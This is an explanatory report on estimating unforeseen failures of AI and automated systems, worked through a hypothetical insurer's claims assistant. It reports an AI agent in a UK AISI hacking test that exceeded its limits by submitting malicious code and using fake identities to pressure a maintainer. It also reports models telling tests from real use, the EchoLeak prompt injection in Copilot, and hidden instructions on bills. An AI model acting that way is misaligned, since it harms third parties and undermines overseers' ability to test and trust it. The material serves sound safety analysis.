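Replay can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody was looking for. With about 700,000 replies, Williams and colleagues calculated that they would detect any new type that occurred in at least 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000. This threshold is nearly seven times the 3/n given by the rule of three, because they wanted to see a new type at least ten times before relying on their audit to spot it and allowed for up to ten new types at once. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not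 appear in a replay of 1 million.

The insurer could do something similar whenever its supplier updates the model, since it has 200,000 real claims from the past year. If it replayed all of them and found no wrongful refusals, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about three a year. Replaying the claims would take little work compared with establishing the right answer for each one. The OpenAI study also left out conversations with file attachments, and the insurer's claims consist almost entirely of attachments.

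### Estimating what the register still lacks

The rule of three applies to a failure that the team has thought of. To estimate how often the assistant will fail in ways not listed in the register, the team can use a result from the statistician I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing.

Suppose the team runs 10,000 tests and sorts the failures by type. Some types turn up many times, and 12 types turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of tests:

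12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

This works because a test picked at random from the 10,000 has a 12 in 10,000 chance of being one of the 12 whose type appeared only once, and so of having a type not found in the other 9,999. The next test is in nearly the same position relative to the 10,000 already done, so the chance that its type is new is about the same.

If next year's claims resemble the tests, the insurer can expect about 240 of the 200,000 claims (0.12%) to fail in ways that its register doesn't list. The estimate doesn't show how serious these failures will be. It also doesn't show whether they will all come from one missing type or from a hundred types that cause two or three each.

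Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this estimate to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species they have missed. He ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to other software, on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the library had not crashed, and 447 paths through its code had each come up exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 / 63.6 million, or seven in a million. A new kind of crash would also count as a new path, so this was an upper estimate for the chance of a new kind of crash. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about eight in 10 million.

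Böhme's estimate holds only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and users don't behave like fuzzers. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes counting the failures that users encounter during a trial. The resulting estimate is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 defects and 25 reports, it was below the true value in 47% of the runs.

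They also require a count of how often users met each failure. A risk register lists each defect only once, so the insurer needs a separate log of incidents. That log must also count the claims that went well. Dividing 12 new types by 200 complaints gives 6%, but that is the chance that the next complaint, rather than the next claim, will reveal a new type of failure.

The estimate's precision is a weak point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any mix of types. With 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, it puts the true value within about 5 percentage points of the estimate, so the true value could in principle be 5% even though the estimate is 0.12%. The team would need about 26 million tests to reduce the margin to a tenth of a point. The actual error is usually much smaller than this worst case, but the insurer shouldn't present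 0.12% as an upper limit.

Deciding what counts as a type is a more practical difficulty. If 11 of the 12 single failures each involved a different foreign currency, the team could record them as 11 types or as one type seen 11 times. The estimate would be 0.12% the first way and 0.01% the second. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) recommends a related check for fuzzing, changing the unit of sampling to see whether the estimates still agree.

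The team can also count situations instead of failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea to estimate the share of real use that falls in situations with fewer than a set number of examples. For the insurer, a situation might be a combination of currency, language and type of damage. Counting examples of each would reveal thinly tested edge cases before the assistant fails on one.

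### When the next inputs are different

All these methods use past inputs to make claims about future ones, and the inputs may change. Suppose the assistant has passed 10,000 tests, and the insurer then starts selling policies in another country, so that 1% of its claims are of a kind the team never tested. In the worst case, the assistant fails on all of them. The upper bound is then no longer 0.03% but

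0.99 × 0.03% + 1% ≈ 1.03%

A small change in the inputs has raised the bound 34-fold, and further tests on the old kind of claim would not help. Drift can also be more gradual. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this.

Tests can differ from real use even when the inputs look right. In the calculator case, the replayed conversations were real, but the software around the model differed slightly. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much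 closer to the rate for real ones. A clean run on obviously artificial claims is therefore weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests.

Attackers cause the most trouble for these estimates because their inputs don't come from the distribution that the team sampled. Jones and colleagues simulated people with bad intentions, but not people who adjust their requests after seeing the model's answers. The Good-Turing estimate has a similar gap, because counting failures on honest claims can't show how likely somebody is to think of writing instructions in white letters on a bill.

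The foreign bills show how far off an estimate can be. The assistant fails on 20% of them, but only one claim in 1,000 is in a foreign currency, so it fails on one claim in 5,000 overall. A dishonest customer who discovers the weakness can submit only bills in kroner and try again whenever an attempt doesn't work. For this customer, the failure rate is 20% per claim, a thousand times the overall rate. The team's search measured that 20%, so its tests are still useful against the attacker, as long as the team records the failure rate for foreign bills separately.

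## What do recorded failures show about what assessments missed?

The foreign bills are invented, but investigators have studied some real failures closely enough to establish what the developers had assumed. Four such failures are a fatal crash, a series of traffic violations, a flaw in an office assistant, and a security test that reached real people. For each, the questions are whether an expected-behaviour assessment would have listed the failure and whether somebody could have written the scenario beforehand.

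### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

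| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between not moving and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
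| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. By the time it calculated that a collision was imminent, avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added for fear of violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After that, it began to slow the car only gradually, because the developers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

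The software could predict from a person's movement that they would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. It never assumed in advance that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might want to cross. The investigation's well-known statement that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019) is therefore slightly too strong.

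Whether an expected-behaviour assessment would have listed a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk depends on what the team counted as typical. Signs at the site told pedestrians not to cross, and ten years of crash records for that stretch of road showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. A team relying on those records could have rated the event "unlikely" in good faith. But Uber's operators occasionally saw people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them to deal with it. The company's training material therefore already covered the scenario, but the software's design did not account for it.

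Uber relied on the operator to compensate for the software's limitations, and again assumed expected behaviour, in this case that she would watch the road. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely checked recordings of them. It had also disabled the Volvo's emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. A register can therefore describe a risk correctly but list an inadequate response.

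Experience on the route could not replace such an assessment. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, driving that far without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 536 per 100 million miles, a limit about 500 times the rate on American roads.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out a stop sign from its side. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus doing this, then drove around the front of it and down its other side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation the next month. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by then, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred (*Waymo AV drives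 around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, so it drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

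Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. As with the foreign bills, the average is misleading. Most of those miles involved no stopped school bus, so the failure rate per bus must have been far higher than the rate per mile suggests.

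An expected-behaviour assessment should have listed this failure, because school buses stop on American streets every school day and a car passing a stopped one is an obvious risk. Waymo had clearly designed for the situation, since its cars did slow down or stop at first. The interaction between the two pieces of software would have been much harder to predict, but a team could have retested the behaviour after each release without predicting the cause. A likelihood score that was right in July could have been badly wrong by the end of September.

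It's unclear how well the fix worked. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district had counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the update. Some of the cars in those five cases may still have been running the old software, but that can't explain what happened in January.

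On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These facts are preliminary and come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). As in Tempe, the company had a person in place to catch the software's mistakes or handle cases it could not resolve, and that person made a mistake.

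In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted*, 2026). Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two other problems, entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Road closures and police officers directing traffic are less common than school buses, but they are foreseeable.

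### A flaw in an office assistant

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could email an employee a prompt injection, and Copilot could then pass internal information to the outsider without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and reported that no customers had been attacked.

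The failure required only that an employee ask Copilot an ordinary question. The one unusual element was the email, which was written by someone who was not a Copilot user. An assessment of expected behaviour would therefore have missed the cause, although it might well have included a row for data leaks. The insurer's first register has such a row, written to cover accidental mix-ups.

Greshake and colleagues had described indirect prompt injection two years earlier and demonstrated it on another Microsoft product. Microsoft had evidently taken the warning seriously, because Copilot already had filters against injected instructions, but Aim Security's attack got past them. The company needed people to keep attacking its defences, in addition to listing the threat.

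The insurer compares fairly well because its assistant can open only the current claim's file, so an instruction hidden in one customer's bill can't make it leak other customers' documents. The team chose this control to guard against accidents, but it also works against attackers.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested several AI agents on a hacking challenge over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet, Constellation Research reported in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into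 accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law.

AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI accepted these choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree. AISI also stressed that the public does not get models under these conditions. But the test also relied on an assumption about how the models would behave. AISI told Cyber Daily that it had not previously been clear whether models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend, needed the kind of explicit instructions that might have prevented this.

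This failure doesn't fit any of the four gaps in the insurer's register. Nobody manipulated the input, the testers were the intended users, and hacking was the task. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, ten runs in a sealed copy of the environment would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem, if the model behaved the same way there.

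A general entry such as "the agent attacks something outside the test" was realistic by 21 July at the latest, though that may have been too late to change the set-up. OpenAI disclosed an incident that day, a week before AISI discovered its own. AISI compared its case with that incident and with three that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A more specific entry, describing fake identities pressuring a volunteer, would have been much less obvious.

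Two safeguards didn't require anyone to have predicted what Mythos 5 would do. AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The maintainer also reviewed the code before accepting it, as maintainers normally do.

### How many recorded failures are deliberate?

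Four cases are too few to show which failures are most common. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on a larger set, the AI Incident Database, which is a public collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses. Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the ways AI causes harm into six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Definition | Example |
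|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that create fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user does harm with the system against the developer's intentions | Criminals using ChatGPT to write malicious software |
| Attack | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased | An algorithm that miscalculated disabled people's care hours |
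| Failure of human oversight | People and the system together fail to catch a mistake | Reviewers who accepted false accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm in the setting where people put it | Gunshot detectors that slowed police responses to emergency calls |

Hoffmann counts the first three mechanisms as intentional and the rest as unintentional. In a random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved an AI failure, by far the most common mechanism. Another 48 involved either harm by design or misuse, but the available information didn't show which. Since both are intentional, at least 24% of the sample was deliberate. Hoffmann also found that most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms, which suggests that between a quarter and a half were deliberate. These limits are approximate because one incident can involve several mechanisms.

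Much of that deliberate harm has little to do with manipulated inputs. An app that produces fake nude images, for example, works as its developer and user intend. Most of the attacks in the database took place in experiments and harmed nobody, although attempts to get chatbots past their safeguards were a common exception.

Some manipulated inputs are classified as misuse. Groups of TikTok users reported posts by minority creators, knowing that the platform's software would sometimes automatically remove a post after enough complaints, even if it broke no rules. The reports were manipulated inputs, and sending them required no knowledge of the software's internal workings.

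### The case for looking at ordinary failures first

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that debates about AI policy often take for granted that the systems work. Many do not, and people suffer when organisations rely on them. On this view, a team that spends its time imagining ingenious attackers may be neglecting the more basic question of whether the system does what its makers promise.

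Hoffmann's examples support this argument. In one, Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, and it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. The calculations were wrong for more than 19% of recipients. The algorithm was meant for people with serious health conditions, so it failed on typical inputs. Checking 15 randomly chosen cases against a correct calculation would have had about a 96% chance of finding an error. Neither the agency nor the supplier found the problem until a lawsuit forced them to look.

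An even cruder check would have helped in Britain, where immigrants had to pass an English test. The testing company used voice recognition to detect people who took the test for somebody else, and over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. The 97% figure was implausible even without considering unusual scenarios, so a competent assessment of expected behaviour, with somebody monitoring the totals, would have been a great improvement.

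Attackers' methods can be just as ordinary. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared academic research on adversarial examples with what security companies see in practice. An attacker can use a gradient to work out which way to change each pixel. The phishing pages (fake login pages) that had evaded a commercial detector mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. This agrees with what Gilmer and colleagues had found about actual attackers.

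The two arguments have different consequences for a register. If attackers use simple means, the team should test simple attacks before elaborate ones, but the register still needs a row for attackers. That row becomes more important, because far more people can crop a picture than can calculate a gradient. The taxonomy in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* itself counts failure under adversarial attack or in unfamiliar conditions among the ways a system can fail to work.

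The argument that ordinary failures matter more is a stronger challenge, because a team's time is limited. Suppose the claims assistant misreads 1% of its 200,000 bills a year by an average of €50. The errors would total €100,000, some of it at customers' expense. Attackers would need 100 successful claims at the €1,000 limit to match that. Even if one claim in 100 contained an attack, the 57 successes a year calculated earlier would cost at most €57,000. If those numbers hold, the insurer would be right to work on its bill reading first. But fraud could become ten times worse in a month if a working trick spread online, while bill reading is unlikely to worsen that quickly without a software change.

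A team can't use incident counts to decide how to divide its time, because the counts don't measure harm. One entry in the database may describe a single event or combine many related ones. The Arkansas error affected a large share of the people in a state programme, while many attacks in the database affected nobody. Weighting incidents by the number of people harmed might well strengthen the case for spending time on ordinary failures.

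### Would anyone have thought of it at the time?

Most failures look predictable afterwards. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a little-known historical conflict and told some of them how it had supposedly ended, giving different groups different outcomes. When he asked how likely each outcome had been, people tended to give a higher probability to the one they had been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

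An assessment can fairly be faulted only for missing what people knew or could have known before the event. The Tempe crash was clearly foreseeable by this standard, because Uber was already training operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. EchoLeak was also foreseeable, given Greshake and colleagues' earlier demonstrations. For Waymo, the failure to remain stopped was foreseeable, but the particular cause probably was not. The AISI incident is the weakest case, because the closest known precedent was at most a week old when AISI discovered the incident.

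The examples of ordinary failure need the same test. The 97% figure passes because the testing company had it at the time. The Arkansas error is less clear-cut. Officials could have missed even a 19% error rate, because they saw only a changed number of care hours for each person and may have taken many of the cuts for correct decisions. The 15-case check would have worked only if someone had been willing to calculate the right answers by hand.

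Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook how many scenarios a team has to consider. A team that lists every situation it can imagine will probably include the one that later causes harm, along with hundreds that never happen. If Uber's engineers had written 500 scenarios, a critic could still have picked out the fatal one and asked why nobody acted on it. That criticism would have been fair because the operators actually encountered people crossing the road, but it would be less fair for a scenario that nobody had ever seen.

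These cases are also a selected sample, because investigators study systems that failed and seldom study prevented failures. The cases therefore don't show how many companies made equally narrow assessments and had no accident, or how often a company prevented a failure by listing an attack or an edge case. They are good evidence that narrow assessments can contribute to serious failures, but they can't show how much a broader assessment lowers the risk.

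### What goes unrecorded

The AI Incident Database relies on journalists, so it overrepresents incidents that attract attention. Hoffmann suspects that it therefore overstates the share of misuse, particularly of generative AI, and understates the share of less spectacular harm from working systems used in the wrong setting.

Attacks can also go unrecorded, because a thief who copies data leaves the original in place and a company that discovers the theft may keep quiet. Differences in reporting could have a large effect on the comparison. Hoffmann's sample contains 89 AI failures and 48 unclear cases of misuse or harm by design. If journalists were about 1.9 times as likely to report an AI failure as one of these deliberate harms, the two would actually be equally common. Nobody knows the true ratio, or even which kind journalists are more likely to report.

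Near misses are even harder to count. At AISI, an alarm led staff to one malicious code submission, but only a review of all 122 runs showed that agents had overstepped in ten of them. An organisation that dealt only with the alarm would have recorded one incident. Waymo's engineers found the first known case of their school bus problem through their own monitoring, and it led to no citation.

Austin's figures depend on cameras too. In the January incident, the bus's stop-arm cameras recorded the Waymo and five other vehicles passing it. None of the other five became a separate federal case. Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that its cars behave more safely around school buses than human drivers do, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He may be right, but we can't tell from a list of Waymo's violations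 without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered.

The insurer's own records will have a similar bias. A customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses has a reason to complain, although some will give up. If the white text on the repair bill works, the file shows a paid claim and no complaint. The complaints log could therefore contain dozens of wrongful refusals and no successful frauds, even in a year when successful fraud was more common.

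## Which methods find failures that nobody expects?

To find failures that would not show up in its records or in a sample of typical claims, the insurer's team needs a procedure that makes it ask questions it would not otherwise ask. Engineers and security specialists use several such procedures, which differ mainly in whether the search starts with the parts of the system, a harm, the system's intended function, the way people keep the system under control, or an attacker.

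### Starting from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) takes a system apart and asks how each part could fail. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe five steps. The team divides the system into components, states what each one has to do, lists the ways it could fail with their causes and effects, scores each failure, and chooses countermeasures. The score is the product of three ratings from 1 to 5:

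risk priority number = severity × probability × detectability

By the usual convention, a failure that is hard to detect gets a high rating for detectability. (Sulaman and colleagues print this scale the other way round, which would give priority to failures that are easy to detect.)

The detectability rating helps the insurer. Suppose a misread digit scores 2 for severity, 5 for probability and 2 for detectability, because the second program catches most such errors. A misread currency also scores 2 for severity but only 2 for probability, and it scores 5 for detectability because nothing catches it. Both products are 20, so the team would give the rarer error equal priority.

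FMEA requires the team to consider every part, including the second program, but doesn't suggest particular ways a part could fail, so the team still has to think of the currency error. As Sulaman and colleagues point out, a team using FMEA also considers only one cause at a time, so it can miss harms that occur only when two things go wrong together.

### Working back from a harm

A fault tree can represent such combinations. The team starts with one harm, called the top event, and asks what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that logic gates connect the causes. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. If the causes are rare and independent, their probabilities roughly add at an OR gate and multiply at an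 AND gate.

The top event, a wrong payment, happens only if the assistant misreads the bill and the second program misses the error. If the assistant misreads 1% of bills and the second program misses 10% of these errors, 0.1% of bills lead to a wrong payment, or 200 a year.

This calculation fails for foreign bills. The assistant gets 20% of them wrong, so multiplying by 10% gives 2%. The actual rate is 20%, because both programs assume the number on the bill is in euros. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents. Those built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gives too low a figure.

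A second tree, with a wrongful refusal as the top event, has no AND gate because nothing checks refusals, so one mistake by the assistant is enough to cause the harm. The team can learn this without knowing which claims the assistant will refuse or how often. But the team has to think of wrongful refusals first, because a fault tree starts from a harm that someone has already identified.

### Applying guide words to each function

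A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) gives the team more prompts. Chemical engineers developed it in the 1970s, and it now has an international standard. A group of about five or six people divides the system into functions, called nodes, and lists the attributes of each, such as temperature or pressure in a chemical plant. It then combines each attribute with short guide words to imagine deviations from the design. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) includes "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of" and "other than" among the common guide words.

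The table applies guide words to two of the claims assistant's functions, reading a bill and deciding a claim.

| Function and attribute | Guide word | Deviation | Candidate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read bill: total | No | The bill shows no total | The assistant makes up a figure |
| Read bill: copies | More | The customer sends the same bill twice | The insurer pays twice |
| Read bill: text | As well as | The bill contains more than details of the repair | A hidden instruction gets an excluded repair paid |
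| Read bill: pages | Part of | The second page is missing | The assistant overlooks a discount |
| Read bill: currency | Other than | The bill is not in euros | The insurer pays 900 kroner as €900 |
| Read bill: direction of payment | Reverse | The document is a credit note | The insurer pays for something the shop has already refunded |
| Read bill: date | Early | The document is an estimate for future work | The insurer pays for a repair that never happens |
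| Decide claim: reason | Other than | The assistant cites an exclusion that is not in the policy | The insurer refuses a valid claim |

The hidden instruction, the kroner bill and the invented exclusion were missing from the first register. The duplicate bill, the missing page, the credit note and the estimate are new. The team could find them by working through the grid, without first suspecting a problem.

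However, such a table is easy to fill in when some of the answers are already known. A team that combines "text" with "as well as" might write "a friendly note to the insurer" and move on. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the results depend heavily on the analyst's ability and on how the team members interact. The results can also be questionable if the study's boundaries are vague or the team chooses too many or too few guide words.

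HAZOP also assumes that problems come only from deviations from the design. The grid can help reviewers anticipate an invented exclusion, but not identify which plumber's bill will trigger it. The grid does not represent an attacker who changes the bill after every refusal.

### Looking for unsafe control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed to find losses that can occur even when every part does what its designers specified. It comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, which treats safety as a problem of control. In this view, accidents happen when people and machines don't control a system well enough to keep it within safe limits.

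*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them, draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, asks how each command could be unsafe, and works out why that might happen. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.

In the insurer's case, the head of claims controls the assistant and uses alarms from the second program, customers' complaints and a monthly report to decide whether to suspend automatic payments. An analyst using STPA asks four questions about the command to suspend payments.

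| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if the controller does not give the command? | Payments continue while customers exploit a hidden instruction |
| What if giving it causes harm? | The head of claims reacts to a false alarm, and people with flooded homes wait for money |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The head of claims suspends payments only after the monthly report |
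| What if it lasts too long or not long enough? | Payments resume before anyone has blocked the trick, or a long suspension creates a backlog |

If 1% of claims contained a trick that always worked, a month's delay would lead the insurer to make about 167 wrongful payments, worth up to €167,000.

The analyst then asks why the head of claims might fail to act. The second program raises no alarm and the dishonest customers don't complain, so a month of successful fraud looks like a quiet month. The second program and the complaints desk both work as specified, and the head of claims responds sensibly to the available information. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also describes the possibility of a loss when every component in a control loop operates properly.

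The new candidate risk is that nobody would notice a successful fraud. One response is to have a person review a random sample of paid claims every week. The long suspension is a separate candidate risk, because a backlog led a claims handler to forward injury claims to the assistant.

STPA also makes the analyst ask who has the authority to act. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic company that uses AI coding agents internally. Using one of the related methods, they found someone in the published material who could expand an AI system's deployment but no one who could restrict it. Real companies may have such a person without saying so. The insurer's register should name the person who can suspend payments when the head of claims is on holiday.

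Analysts can apply the same questions to the software around a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) did this for a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The hazards it identified included a call to the model that the software never logged, outputs linked to different model versions without anyone knowing, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis. The insurer could have a similar problem if a customer disputes a refusal and nobody can tell which version of the model made it.

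STPA has drawbacks too. It doesn't rank hazards, and Sulaman and colleagues found it hard to work out the causes and design countermeasures. Carlucci and colleagues point out that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. An analysis at the level of the head of claims could also miss the currency problem.

Mylius answers the objection about cost by citing a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the incidents had already happened, so hindsight may have made the defects easier to recognise.

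### Starting from an attacker

Threat modelling begins with the people who might want the system to fail. The insurer's team should consider everybody who can put text in front of the assistant, not just the obvious attacker, a dishonest customer. A repair firm could add a hidden instruction to its standard bill, so that every customer who forwards one unknowingly carries out the attack. A system that looks for suspicious customers would probably miss this.

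The team can go through ATLAS, a catalogue of attack tactics against AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, and check whether each technique would work on the claims assistant. Ready-made risk lists can also help. TAID Working Group's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025), written for European defence, lists both evasion attacks, in which somebody manipulates inputs to fool a trained model, and unknown behaviour in rare critical situations. The entry on rare situations is a useful reminder, but the team still has to work out what those situations are.

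*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier warning that lists of AI risks can look more complete than they are. A catalogue of known techniques can't include one that nobody has recorded. Threat modelling starts from an attacker, so it would not lead the team to the honest customer with a kroner bill.

### Known and unknown scenarios in driving

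The car industry standard ISO 21448 explicitly deals with dangerous situations nobody has listed yet. The older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 adds hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is not good enough for the situation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that such a weakness can come from an incomplete specification or a technical limitation. The circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour is called the triggering condition.

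The Tempe crash fits this description. The software worked as designed when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and the triggering condition was a person crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four classes, by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The same classes can apply to the claims assistant.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
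|---|---|---|
| Known | A typed bill in euros that the assistant handles correctly | A kroner bill, after the team has found the problem |
| Unknown | An untested type of bill that the assistant happens to read correctly | A kroner bill, before the team has found the problem |

Developers try to shrink both unsafe classes, using different methods for each. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains that they test whether the system meets its safety requirements in the known hazardous scenarios and search separately for unknown ones, which become known once found. The insurer could then teach the assistant to convert currencies, which would move kroner bills into the known and safe class.

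The developers must also estimate how likely the system is to meet a hazardous scenario they have not found. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating this residual risk. The Good-Turing estimate addresses much the same question for the insurer. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that the standard also requires monitoring in the field, so the search continues after release.

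Counting scenarios can give a false impression of progress. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of each class in the standard's diagrams represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. If the insurer's team found problems with fifty currencies that customers never use, it would turn fifty unknown scenarios into known ones but prevent no wrong payments.

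The team also has to decide how broad each entry should be. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise a driving model could tolerate in six types of scenario. It recommended separate limits instead of one hazard entry for "sensor noise", because a single limit was stricter than necessary in four of the six. An insurer with a single row for "poor image quality" could make a similar mistake, because a blurred photograph of a bill causes different problems from one of a broken window.

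### Does one method find more than another?

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns a driver of a possible collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher applied STPA, and then another, who had not seen the results, applied FMEA.

STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, with 30 distinct hazards in total. According to the paper's list of hazards, FMEA missed 11 of the 30 and STPA missed eight. The text gives the number found only by STPA as nine, not 11. The discrepancy arises because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA hazards.

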